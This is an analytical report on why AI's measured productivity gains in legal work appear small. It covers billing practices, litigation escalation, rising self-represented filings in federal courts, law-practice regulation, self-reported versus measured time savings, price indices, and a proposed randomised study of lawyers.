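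The type of work largely determines how firms charge. Flat fees accounted for 87.7 percent of invoices at firms that handle traffic offences and 64 percent at immigration firms, but only 10 percent in business and corporate law, 6.7 percent in civil litigation and 2.8 percent in family law. A lawyer can predict how long a visa application will take, but a divorce may take three months or three years, depending on the other spouse. If she quotes a fixed price for the divorce and it runs long, she isn't paid for the extra hours. AI speeds up drafting but doesn't make opponents more predictable, so it removes only part of the reason for billing by the hour.

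Clio's *Legal AI Use Is Widespread in UK&I, But Integration Challenges Remain* (2026) reports faster change in the United Kingdom and Ireland, where fixed or flat fees account for 53 percent of matters and hourly billing for 32 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with 8am's, which counts invoices rather than matters. A flat-fee visa application may produce a single bill while an hourly lawsuit produces one every month, so counting invoices makes flat fees look rarer. Even so, British and Irish lawyers seem to rely on hourly billing much less than American lawyers do, which would make them a useful comparison group.

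Expectations about pricing are well ahead of practice. In Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), 81 percent of in-house respondents expected firms to price most legal work by outcome within five years, and 17 percent expected it within one. As clients, many of these respondents would like that to happen. Clio found that 86 percent of solo firms and 78 percent of small firms had not changed their prices in response to AI.

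### Work moving in-house

A firm loses more when a client stops sending it work than when its own lawyers draft faster. If the client's lawyers use AI to write all 100 contracts, the firm loses $400,000 instead of $80,000, and it can't recover the money by raising its rate or charging a fixed fee. In Everlaw's survey, 54 percent of respondents had already reduced the work they sent to outside firms because of AI, and another 44 percent expected to do so within a year. Pasternak reports that Everlaw's chief legal officer expects the decline to be mostly in low-value tasks that require labour more than expertise.

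These answers are hard to reconcile with the growth in law firms' hours. A respondent who kept one contract in-house and another who kept half the year's work both count towards the 54 percent, so the amount of work that has moved could be small. New demand from regulation and trade disputes could also have offset the loss. In another survey, the share of general counsel (the heads of companies' legal departments) who used outside service providers to handle increases in work and risk rose from 32 to 47 percent in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal Teams Lean More on Outside Providers and AI, Survey Shows* (2026). FTI Consulting, which sells such services, published that survey with the software company Relativity, and "outside service providers" may include consultants as well as law firms. Companies may well be doing more of their routine drafting themselves while buying more advice.

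### Why billing does not explain a smaller reported gain

Hourly billing could reduce a firm's revenue from AI and make lawyers less willing to use it. The evidence for an effect on revenue is stronger, at least for small firms. According to Clio, about seven in ten solo lawyers and three quarters of small firms use AI for legal work, although most have not changed their prices. Hourly billing evidently has not stopped them from trying AI, but Clio's figures don't show whether it stops them from using it every day.

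Neither effect explains why a lawyer who uses AI would feel less helped by it. If she drafts a memo in two hours instead of four, her firm may earn less, but she still knows she saved two hours. Anthropic interviewed only people who already used Claude, so reluctance to adopt AI cannot by itself explain why legal workers came last in its ranking. Billing could matter indirectly if lawyers who charge by the hour practise less with AI or use it only for minor unbilled tasks. Some may also measure productivity in billable hours, as their firms do, and so not mention time savings when asked about it. Anthropic does not report how its legal respondents charged for their work, so these possibilities cannot be tested with its data.

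Many lawyers, including those in government and in-house departments, do not bill by the hour. A lawyer who works for a contingency fee receives a share of what her client wins and nothing if the client loses, so she keeps all the time she saves. Most Danish legal professionals work in the public sector, yet they use AI on fewer days than other chatbot users, so something other than hourly billing must account for much of the difference.

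No study appears to have directly tested the effect of hourly billing by comparing the time AI saves lawyers who bill by the hour with the time it saves lawyers on fixed fees. Simply comparing firms would mislead, because flat-fee work is more routine and AI may speed it up more however it is billed. Immigration law would be a good place to start, since about a third of invoices there are not flat fees. The 42 percent of firms in 8am's data that use both methods would be better still, because a researcher could follow the same lawyer doing similar work under each.

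## Courts, opponents and professional rules as limits on faster work

A lawyer on a fixed fee loses nothing by working faster, but her client's lawsuit may still take almost as long as before. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that even very capable AI will not, by default, get clients the results they want at lower cost. It gives three reasons. Professional rules restrict who may offer legal services and who may own the firms that do. Opponents match each other's extra effort. And some steps can't proceed until a person, such as a judge, acts, however fast the documents arrive.

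In their essay, Curl, then a law student at Harvard, and the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish the outputs of legal work, such as briefs and contracts, from its outcomes, such as a settled dispute or a closed deal. The trials on legal tasks measured outputs, but clients pay for outcomes, and Curl and colleagues doubt that cheaper outputs will make outcomes cheaper.

### How much faster a whole matter goes

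If AI speeds up only part of a matter, the rest limits the gain. Let p be the share of the matter's time that AI speeds up, and s the number of times faster that part goes. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI does 40 percent of the work on a matter twice as fast, the whole matter goes 1 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 1.25, times as fast. If it does that part ten times as fast, the whole matter goes 1.56 times as fast. The limit is 1.67, because the other 60 percent still takes just as long. Doubling the speed of 80 percent of the work would also make the matter go 1.67 times as fast, so lawyers may gain more from using AI on more of their work than from a faster model.

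The formula can be applied to a lawyer's hours or to calendar time, and the results can differ a lot. Suppose a lawsuit lasts 18 months, with three spent waiting for the lawyers to read and write and 15 spent waiting for replies, hearing dates and rulings. If the lawyers work twice as fast, the case takes 16.5 months, which is only 1.09 times as fast and hardly noticeable to the client. But lawyers work on other cases while they wait, so a slow court lowers their output per hour only if it limits how many cases they can finish in a year.

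### When both sides file more

The formula assumes that the amount of work stays the same. That amount may change in a lawsuit, because the result depends partly on how one side's work compares with the other's.

In a hypothetical dispute over $120,000, each side spends 100 hours at $400 an hour, with 40 hours on writing four filings and 60 on other work. Four more filings would raise a side's chance of winning by ten percentage points, worth $12,000, unless the other side did the same. Without AI, those filings would take 40 hours and cost $16,000, so neither side writes them. AI halves the writing time and cuts the cost to $8,000, so each side does better by filing more, whatever the other does. Each extra filing also takes the opponent an hour to read. If both sides file four more, each spends 104 hours on the case instead of 100, and neither is more likely to win.

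| Situation | Side A's hours | Side B's hours | A's chance of winning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, four filings each | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| With AI, four filings each | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| With AI, A files eight and B files four | 100 | 84 | 60 |
| With AI, eight filings each | 104 | 104 | 50 |

Both sides end up in the last row, with the same chances of winning as before AI and slightly larger bills. The judge has 16 filings to read instead of eight. Both sides would prefer the second row, but neither can rely on the other to stop at four filings.

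The numbers are invented, but they show why this kind of competition cannot explain small reported gains. Each side now produces 92 percent more filings per hour. The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers how many more hours the same work would have taken without AI. A's lawyer would truthfully answer 40, a time saving of 38 percent. She would report a large gain even though her client had gained nothing.

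Curl and colleagues' main historical evidence comes from discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Computer searches should have made discovery cheaper, but one side can demand far too much, and the other can bury the useful pages among useless ones. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page used at trial. Among Fortune 200 companies, average costs in large lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues accept that the evidence is too limited to show how digital documents affected costs. Companies were also storing far more documents, so costs could have risen even without these tactics.

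Courts can stop the escalation. In the example, a judge who limited each side to four filings would save each side 24 hours. Many courts already limit the length of filings, and federal judges can appoint a neutral expert instead of letting each side hire its own.

### Federal court filings since ChatGPT

The best recent evidence on court volumes concerns people without lawyers. Zhang and colleagues report that the number of cases involving self-represented people in US federal courts, excluding prisoners' petitions, rose from 22,234 in fiscal 2022 to 41,377 in fiscal 2025. To separate AI from changes that affected whole courts, they compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts, since prisoners presumably have little access to chatbots. The self-represented share of cases rose 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners than among prisoners, or 5.7 points more after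 allowing for an earlier trend. In civil rights cases, where the plaintiff has to write a complaint, the self-represented share rose from 26 to 38 percent. Filings did not rise in California's small-claims courts, where a claim is a one-page form.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations for the increase in self-represented cases, including rising household debt and weaker federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law. Debt does not explain the increase well, because people who fall behind on their debts are usually defendants, and *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) shows that the increase came almost entirely from plaintiffs. Self-represented plaintiffs brought about 19,700 cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in fiscal 2025, while the number of self-represented defendants fell. Weaker enforcement is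 harder to dismiss, because people may sue when an agency no longer does it for them, and the comparison with prisoners does not rule that out.

Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, including some by lawyers. The detector flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent from early 2026. Georgetown Law doubts such detectors, which can misjudge people writing in a second language. But this detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the rise.

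There is also more activity within each case. Shah and Levy counted entries on the docket, the court's running list of filings, orders and other events, in the first 180 days. By the spring of 2025, self-represented cases had 23.3 entries on average, up 38 percent from before AI. Cases with lawyers on both sides had 22.5, up 23 percent. The increase in cases with lawyers on both sides is the closest thing to evidence that lawyers are matching each other's effort, but it is indirect, because docket entries include the judge's own orders and the count does not show who was responding to whom. The count also does not show how long the filings are, which is one of the things that worries judges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026).

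Filings by people without lawyers also create work for opposing lawyers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns businesses that some claimants use AI to produce many weak filings full of citations, which raise defence costs and the pressure to settle. A defence lawyer may answer each filing faster with AI and still spend more hours on the case.

The extra filings do not seem to do better in court. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked for signs of AI in self-represented complaints, such as unusually even sentence lengths and words that chatbots favour. The flagged complaints cited 37 percent more law per thousand words than the others. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the rest, and plaintiffs with flagged complaints won no more often than the others. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may have made complaints easier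 to draft without widening access to justice. People with weak cases may also be more likely to use AI, so the higher dismissal rate does not show that AI made any complaint worse.

### Whether judges are falling behind

Congress sets the number of federal judges and rarely increases it, so a surge in cases could create a long backlog. Curl and colleagues cite the law professor Yonathan Arbel, who predicts that AI will multiply the volume of litigation two to five times. He calculates that spending the country's entire $2.7 billion civil legal aid budget on the federal courts instead would raise their capacity by at most 30 percent.

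So far the increase is much smaller than that. Shah and Levy put civil filings in fiscal 2025 at 14.4 percent above the average before AI. The share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days was about the same as in 2015 to 2019, although the number of these cases had roughly doubled, from 2,000 to over 4,000 a quarter. The results are similar for cases that ended within 90 days or a year. Federal judges have therefore kept up, though perhaps by spending less time on each case. State courts, which handle more than 90 percent of American cases, may be under more strain. According to Curl and colleagues, some had already responded to a surge in debt-collection lawsuits by leaving decisions to court assistants.

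Courts can use AI too. In Pakistan, courts resolved more cases after judges learned to use a chatbot built for them, and Curl and colleagues cite an early report that AI is helping Brazilian courts close cases faster. In the United States, however, interim guidance from 2024 bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, according to Shah and Levy. AI could still shorten the time judges spend reading and summarising, without making decisions for them. Curl and colleagues object to replacing judges altogether, but they describe their wish to keep people involved as a value judgement rather than a forecast.

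### Who may practise law and own law firms

American states forbid people without a licence from applying the law to someone else's situation, and most also forbid non-lawyers from owning a share of a law firm. These rules protect lawyers from cheaper competitors and can stop a charity or software company from offering the public a legal service, but they don't stop a licensed lawyer from using AI.

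Upsolve, a nonprofit, trained volunteers to help New Yorkers fill out a form for answering debt-collection lawsuits. More than 70 percent of defendants in such cases lose because they never respond. A federal judge protected the volunteers from prosecution for practicing law without a license, but an appeals court threw out that order in September 2025. A company whose AI tool gave the same advice would face similar uncertainty, according to Curl and colleagues. Those rules are harder to enforce against general chatbots. Self-representation rose while the rules were in force, so they evidently have not kept people from asking ChatGPT.

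In 2020, Arizona let non-lawyers own law firms, and Utah set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which approved organisations could apply for exemptions from both the ownership and the practice rules. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) describes what happened by April 2025.

| | Arizona | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers may own firms | Yes | With an exemption |
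| Non-lawyers or software may give legal advice | No | With an exemption |
| Approved organisations, 2022 | 19 | 39 |
| Approved organisations, April 2025 | 136 | 11 |

The number of organisations in Utah's sandbox fell because regulators tightened the conditions, not because the organisations failed. In both states, most served individuals rather than companies, as intended. Reformers had also hoped for new technology, but no organisation in Utah's sandbox was using advanced software to give legal help without a lawyer's oversight, and few in either state used generative AI, according to LawNext (2025). The Stanford researchers suggest that Utah's market was too small and its rules changed too often to attract investment. Their data predate the current generation of models, so a software company might find the same exemption more useful now.

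The evidence on harm conflicts. Utah recorded only 20 complaints, or about one for every 5,869 services. The low rate is reassuring, but complaints will miss some of the harm because clients often cannot tell when legal work is bad. LawNext (2026) reports that a newspaper investigation in Arizona found consumer complaints, legal loopholes and poor oversight. Some of the regulators had earned money by helping firms apply for licences, according to Arizona PBS's *Scrutiny grows over Arizona’s non-lawyer-owned law firms* (2026).

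England and Wales allow non-lawyers to own law firms, and these firms can choose between two regulators. This system has also had problems with oversight. In 2024 the board that supervises legal regulators criticised the largest regulator for its handling of the law firm Axiom Ince, which collapsed in 2023. Curl and colleagues give no figures on whether English legal services became cheaper or faster.

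Washington State has approved a sandbox like Utah's, but Tennessee decided against non-lawyer ownership in 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *Tennessee decides against non-lawyer investors owning firms*). Illinois has banned its lawyers from sharing fees with firms in other states that have non-lawyer owners (Law360, *Ill. Gov. Signs Bill Restricting PE Role In Legal Industry*). None of these experiments has measured output per hour, so they cannot show how much the rules limit productivity.

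### Work without an opponent, and unmet demand

Much legal work has no opponent. A lawyer who drafts a will or advises a company on complying with a new regulation can pass all the time saved on to the client, and Curl and colleagues accept that their point about opponents does not apply to estate planning. A reader of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published their essay, described a friend who had a chatbot prepare a document and paid a lawyer only to review it. The review cost a fraction of what he had paid earlier for a full consultation on a similar matter.

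Escalation is less clear in contract work. Both sides usually want the deal, so their lawyers are not simply competing for shares of a fixed sum, but they still compete over the wording. Merger agreements grew from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. Curl and colleagues cite this growth as a sign of escalation, but they also cite John Coates, who thinks the extra pages are a valuable response to new legal risks. If he is right, lawyers used some of their time to write better contracts, a gain in quality that a count of hours would miss, although someone still has to understand the longer agreements before signing.

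Cheaper work may also reach people who would otherwise have gone without legal help. Zhang and colleagues describe a person with a legal problem as choosing between hiring a lawyer, going to court alone and giving up. AI makes going alone easier, so it attracts people who would otherwise have given up or hired a lawyer. Cases with lawyers rose 21 percent between fiscal 2022 and 2025, though they were still 3 percent below their 2019 level. They should have fallen if AI had mainly replaced lawyers. Household spending on legal services, adjusted for prices, also stayed above its pre-pandemic trend.

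More cases can mean more successes even if the success rate does not change. Shah and Levy found that settlements in self-represented cases rose from about 390 to over 900 a quarter, counting only cases that ended within 180 days. Some of those plaintiffs presumably got money or another remedy they would not have had without AI. Most of this gain in legal outcomes would not appear in any lawyer's productivity.

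### Similar limits in other occupations

Other occupations face some of these limits. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld received five times its usual number of submissions, many written by AI, and temporarily closed to submissions. Shah and Levy point out that a court cannot hire more judges the way a magazine can hire more editors.

Marketing is an even closer parallel, because companies compete for the same customers and an advertisement is worth less if every rival produces twice as many. Yet marketing professionals reported saving the largest share of their hours of any occupation in Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, so this kind of competition evidently does not prevent large reported savings.

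Medicine also restricts who may practise, but it has created new roles to ease the limit. Nurse practitioners, who do some work once reserved for doctors, date from the 1960s. Seven American states have created a similar tier of legal workers below lawyers, and another ten are considering it, according to Curl and colleagues. Many jobs also have steps that depend on someone else, such as code review in programming, but in litigation the other person is an opponent who is trying to win and is entitled to respond. Litigation therefore has stronger limits than most office work, while a lawyer who drafts wills faces much the same limits as an accountant who prepares tax returns.

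## Measuring legal output and attributing changes to AI

The surveys that rank lawyers against other workers rely on people's guesses about how long a job would have taken without AI. Official statistics avoid this guesswork but may not count finished legal work at all. Neither shows by itself whether AI caused a change.

### Reported and measured time savings

The clearest evidence that people misjudge how AI affects their own speed comes from software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the large open-source projects they were working on, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would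 take with and without AI. The trial then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each of the 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

The researchers defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a value of −0.20 means that jobs took 20 percent less time. They estimated it with a regression that allowed for the predicted difficulty of each job. The table applies the results to a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

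| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers were 19 percent slower with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but afterward believed they had been 20 percent faster.

They logged the time for each job themselves, so bad timekeeping probably doesn't explain their error. They went wrong in comparing jobs done with AI to jobs done without it. Lawyers face the same difficulty even if they keep careful timesheets, because a timesheet can record that a contract took eight hours with AI but not how long it would have taken without it.

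The slowdown finding is out of date. The developers mostly used models from early 2025, on projects that they knew extremely well and that had strict standards for new code. Becker and colleagues found evidence that five features of the setting contributed to the slowdown, and they warned against applying the result to other kinds of work. The misjudgement may be more general, but few researchers have looked for it. In May 2026, METR (2026) knew of no other study that had used the same measure in a survey and a field experiment on the same workers.

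Errors in self-reported savings would put law in the wrong place in the ranking only if lawyers misjudged their savings more, or less, than people in other occupations do. METR's survey of 349 technical workers, carried out between February and April 2026, gives some reason to think that groups differ in this way. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, and METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and marked their estimates down. Lawyers have been reading since 2023 about colleagues fined for citing invented cases, which could make their estimates similarly cautious, however much time AI saves them. This is speculation, but it would help explain how law could rank last in Anthropic's interviews and still do well in trials.

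METR also asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent thought AI made their tasks three times as fast but their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. A litigator might have AI compile a 40-page chronology for a dispute that is about to settle. She could accurately report that AI did this ten hours faster than she would have, but her client would gain very little. The Real-Time Population Survey also measures speed, so its figures for law could overstate the gain in value for the same reason.

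Seven of METR's respondents reported gains in value of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could examine public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Extreme answers like these can raise a survey's average. The survey is also not representative, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

In law, the closest thing to a comparison of reported and measured savings comes from the student trials. Participants judged AI's help correctly in one trial and wrongly in another. A law firm could run a better test at little cost by allowing AI on a random half of its routine matters, asking the lawyers afterwards how much time AI had saved them, and comparing their answers with the difference in recorded hours between the two halves.

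### Missing tasks and eager users

METR began a second developer trial in August 2025. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, while the 47 new ones took 4 percent less. The margins of error run from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the first group, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the second, so both ranges include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable because of selection bias and thinks the true gain is probably larger.

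Some developers had declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

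The same thing could easily happen in a law firm. Suppose a lawyer has ten contracts that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time on five of them but doesn't speed up the rest. AI would save her 25 of 100 hours, or 25 percent. If she keeps four of the five contracts that AI speeds up out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the trial covers only six contracts. AI saves five of 60 hours on those, so the trial finds a saving of about 8 percent.

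Outside trials, selection usually leads to overestimates of AI's benefits, because people who take it up tend to differ from those who don't. In the invented figures below, lawyers who use AI close 25 percent more matters in 2025 than lawyers who don't.

| Matters closed per lawyer | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers who now use AI | 46 | 50 | +4 |
| Lawyers who do not | 38 | 40 | +2 |
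| Gap between them | 8 | 10 | +2 |

Most of the gap in matters closed between AI users and non-users existed before anyone had a chatbot. Difference-in-differences accounts for this by comparing the change in one group with the change in the other. If AI users had improved only as much as non-users, they would have closed 48 matters in 2025. They closed 50, so the estimated effect of AI is two matters, or about 4 percent.

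A difference-in-differences comparison of lawyers who use AI with lawyers who don't assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. That assumption fails if, for example, the AI users are mostly third-year associates, who would be getting faster anyway. Researchers can check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate before AI arrived, but this does not guarantee that they would have continued to. The method also can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes that reached the users at the same time, such as a new document system or a promotion.

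### What Danish pay records rule out

Humlum and Vestergaard used a difference-in-differences comparison of this kind to find that chatbots had no effect on pay or hours. Denmark suits the method well because its monthly records of pay and hours go back to 2008. In the 2025 version of the study, they followed workers until June 2024 and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent, compared with 2 percent in the 2026 version. The null result also held for daily users and for people who reported large gains.

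In Denmark, as in the United States, early-career employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not, and found that early-career employment had not fallen more at the adopters. Comparing only exposed and unexposed occupations would have suggested that AI caused the decline.

Estimates for a single occupation are much less precise than the average. In the 2025 version they generally rule out only changes of more than 6 percent. AI could therefore have raised Danish lawyers' pay by 4 or 5 percent without the study detecting it.

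A rise that large would be surprising in any case, because little of a productivity gain reaches workers' pay. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that 3 to 7 percent does, which is at the low end of earlier estimates for other kinds of productivity gain. Danish legal professionals who used AI reported saving 2.6 percent of their hours. If 3 to 7 percent of that gain reached their pay, it would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 percent, or roughly 500 to 1,100 kroner a year on a salary of 600,000. The smallest effect on lawyers' pay that the study could reliably detect is more than 30 times larger. Pay records would therefore look much the same whether AI saved lawyers nothing, 2.6 percent of their time or several times that.

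The estimate of 3 to 7 percent also depends on the time savings that workers reported. If they overstated those savings, the actual gain was smaller and a larger share of it reached their pay, but pay records cannot show whether they did. The share may also be smaller for lawyers than for other workers, since most Danish legal professionals work in the public sector, where employers have no extra revenue to share when staff work faster.

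AI may already have raised some people's pay by helping them change jobs. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have switched occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. There were too few of them to affect average earnings. They moved mostly into IT support and office work, which do not require formal credentials, so people who want to become lawyers mostly can't raise their pay this way.

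The Danish method would be better applied to finished work. Courts and prosecutors' offices count the cases they close. Comparing the change in those counts between offices that encouraged AI and offices that did not would directly test whether encouraging AI affects output, as long as the mix of cases stayed similar.

### The price of an hour and the price of a contract

Statisticians usually estimate law firms' real output by dividing revenue by a price index, rather than by counting cases or contracts. The result therefore depends on which service the index prices. An index that prices an hour of a lawyer's time follows hourly rates, while one that prices a finished contract also has to reflect how many hours the contract takes.

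To measure prices in consulting, which like law sells expert time, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has each firm in its survey select a real contract and keeps the service constant from month to month. The firm updates each person's hourly rate and the share of its standard price that it would expect to receive, while the number of hours normally stays the same. If the service comes to need fewer hours, the bureau updates the hours and treats the result as a price change. A project that takes 20 percent fewer hours at the same rates therefore counts as 20 percent cheaper, as it would to a client.

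Measured productivity depends heavily on whether legal prices work this way. The table shows what statisticians would calculate under each method for a firm that bills $400 an hour, drafts 100 contracts, and cuts the time for each from ten hours to eight.

| After AI | Revenue | Real output if the hour is priced | Productivity if the hour is priced | Real output if the contract is priced | Productivity if the contract is priced |
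|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 contracts, rate still $400 | −20% | −20% | No change | No change | +25% |
| 100 contracts, rate raised to $500 | No change | −20% | No change | No change | +25% |
| 125 contracts, rate still $400 | No change | No change | No change | +25% | +25% |

In the first row, the index of hourly rates doesn't change, so the fall in revenue counts as a 20 percent fall in real output. Hours also fall by 20 percent, so measured productivity is unchanged, even though the firm drafts 25 percent more contracts per hour. Raising the rate makes no difference, because the index rises with it and cancels out the extra revenue. Faster drafting therefore can't raise measured productivity when the firm bills by the hour and statisticians deflate its revenue with an index of hourly rates.

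The consulting rule avoids this only if the firm notices that the standard contract now takes eight hours and tells the bureau. Law firms review their rates every year but may have little reason to reconsider how long an example contract would take. If the firm reported nine hours instead of eight, the first row would show a productivity gain of 11 percent instead of 25 percent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index* for legal services was 7.5 percent higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, on preliminary figures. Its average increase between 2009 and early 2018 was about 3 percent a year. Much of the recent rise was a 4.7 percent increase between December and January, when many firms raise their rates.

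At the firms that Thomson Reuters tracks, hours rose 2.7 percent and rates rose 7.0 percent in the first quarter of 2026, so revenue rose about 10 percent. The official price index averaged 7.7 percent higher than a year earlier over the same quarter. Adjusting revenue for that increase leaves real output growth of about 2 percent, slightly less than the growth in hours, so measured productivity was flat or slightly down. This method is almost bound to show little change in productivity, because revenue is hours multiplied by rates, and dividing it by a price index that moves with rates leaves roughly the hours.

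The same figures can't show whether the index reflects faster work. If contracts were taking fewer hours and the bureau were recording it, the index would rise more slowly than hourly rates. It rose much more slowly than the 11.4 percent increase in Wells Fargo's survey of standard rates, but slightly faster than the rates Thomson Reuters reports. Legal workers say AI saves them 3.5 percent of their hours in total, so the change within one year must be smaller, and the rate increases from the two sources differ by more than that.

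The real value added by American legal services (what the industry produces minus what it buys from other industries) fell 3.0 percent between 2022 and 2024, according to the *Chain-Type Quantity Index for Real GDP* in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. In 2023 alone it fell 2.5 percent, while hours worked rose 2.2 percent, according to an early release of FRED's *Hours Worked for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*. These figures imply that output per hour fell by about 4.6 percent in the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The calculation is rough because the two series come from different agencies. It is also very weak evidence of AI's effect, because few lawyers can have been using AI heavily in 2023.

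Errors in measuring the price of legal work distort comparisons between occupations more than they distort national output. In 2012 businesses bought about 71 percent of the legal services sold in the United States, and individuals about 24 percent. A contract that a manufacturer buys counts as a cost of production, so if statisticians understate the law firm's output, they overstate the manufacturer's value added by the same amount. National output is still correct, but the gain appears in manufacturing instead of law. The error affects the national total only for legal services sold to households, government or foreign clients. A ranking of industries by measured productivity could therefore put law near the bottom purely because of how statisticians price legal work.

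The remedy is to measure the price of finished work. Lawyers already charge flat fees for most traffic cases and immigration matters. Statisticians could also collect the total bill for a standard lease or an uncontested divorce, however the lawyer bills. This would be harder for large lawsuits, since no two are alike.

### Better work and late gains

Even a perfect count of contracts would miss improvements in their quality. Suppose AI flags an ambiguous renewal clause that an associate would have missed, and the two companies avoid a lawsuit as a result. If each would have paid its lawyers $40,000 for the lawsuit, the clients are $80,000 better off. But the firm that drafted the contract earns no more than before and the litigators lose $80,000 in fees, so the legal industry's official output falls.

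Researchers could in principle count disputes, but disputes are rare and may take several years to emerge. If one contract in 100 led to a dispute and AI halved that rate, a researcher would need to follow about 4,700 contracts drafted with AI and 4,700 drafted without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Expert graders, like the professors in the student trials, are quicker. But good prose can hide errors, as it did in the Boston Consulting Group trial, so graders need to check legal work against the facts and the law separately from judging how well it reads. This check takes about as long as any other careful review.

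Timing also makes AI's effect on productivity hard to measure. A firm that adopts AI has to train its lawyers, write policies and build templates before it benefits. Those hours count as work, but the templates and training don't count as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, a pattern that the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

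This could happen at a firm of ten lawyers who each work 1,800 hours a year. Before AI, the firm completes 1,800 matters at ten hours each. The time savings and set-up hours below are assumptions.

| Year | Hours spent on set-up | Hours per matter | Matters completed | Matters per hour, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 10.0 | 1,800 | |
| 1 | 600 | 9.8 | 1,776 | −1.4% |
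| 2 | 200 | 9.6 | 1,854 | +3.0% |
| 3 | 100 | 9.4 | 1,904 | +5.8% |

Someone who studied the firm after one year would conclude that AI had made it less productive, even though every matter took less time. By the third year, the figures slightly overstate the productivity gain from AI, because the lawyers are still using templates that the firm paid for in the first year.

Humlum and Vestergaard think Denmark shows signs of being early in such a curve. By late 2024, nearly a third of workers in the exposed occupations had taken a course on AI, and 38 percent had an employer with its own chatbot. Among chatbot users whose employers had done nothing about AI, 8 percent had new tasks such as checking AI output, compared with about 17 percent of those whose employers had taken some action. None of these changes had yet affected pay or hours.

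A technology with no lasting benefit would also show plenty of investment and no visible return at this stage, so that pattern alone can't confirm the J-curve. Pay and hours don't measure productivity, so they can't show a dip in it. The J-curve can be tested only if someone states in advance when the gains should arrive and records set-up time separately so that it can be excluded from the calculation. For law, the obvious place to look is firms that bought AI tools in 2023 and 2024, which should by now be past the worst of the dip.

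### A study that could settle the question

The study would take place in law firms, legal departments and government offices, with practising lawyers working on real files. Researchers would give an AI tool to randomly chosen practice groups, starting with a few and adding more every quarter until all of them had it. The groups still waiting would show what would have happened without the tool. Because everyone would eventually get it, there should be fewer of the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. Researchers should assign the tool to whole groups rather than individual lawyers, because colleagues share templates and review each other's drafts.

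Researchers would compare groups of lawyers by when each group received access, including lawyers who never used the tool. Comparing only those who used it would reintroduce selection bias.

Every lawyer would record all her hours, including hours she can't bill, with separate codes for training and for checking AI output. Researchers would count the matters each group closes and weight each type by the hours it usually took before AI:

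output per hour = (matters closed of each type × usual hours for that type, added up) / hours actually worked

If a group closes 30 leases that used to take ten hours each and five loan agreements that used to take 60 hours each, it has done 600 standard hours of work. If the work took 500 hours, output per hour is 20 percent higher than before. The measure doesn't depend on billing rates, so it works equally well for a law firm, a prosecutor's office and a company's legal department. Someone outside the group would have to classify each matter when it opens, or lawyers could make themselves look more productive by labelling simple matters as complex.

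Outside lawyers would grade a random sample of the finished work without knowing which groups had the tool. Researchers would also ask the participating lawyers every month how much time they thought they were saving, to test how reliable self-reports are in law. The researchers would need to run the same study on accountants or marketers to find out whether lawyers gain less than people in other occupations.

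The number of groups needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose output per hour varies between groups with a standard deviation of 10 percent. A simple comparison of half the groups with the other half would need roughly ten groups to detect a 20 percent gain, about what students achieved on single assignments. It would need around 350 to detect a 3 percent gain, about what surveys report for a whole week. Following the same groups before and after they get the tool would reduce both numbers, but a single firm could still detect only a large gain.

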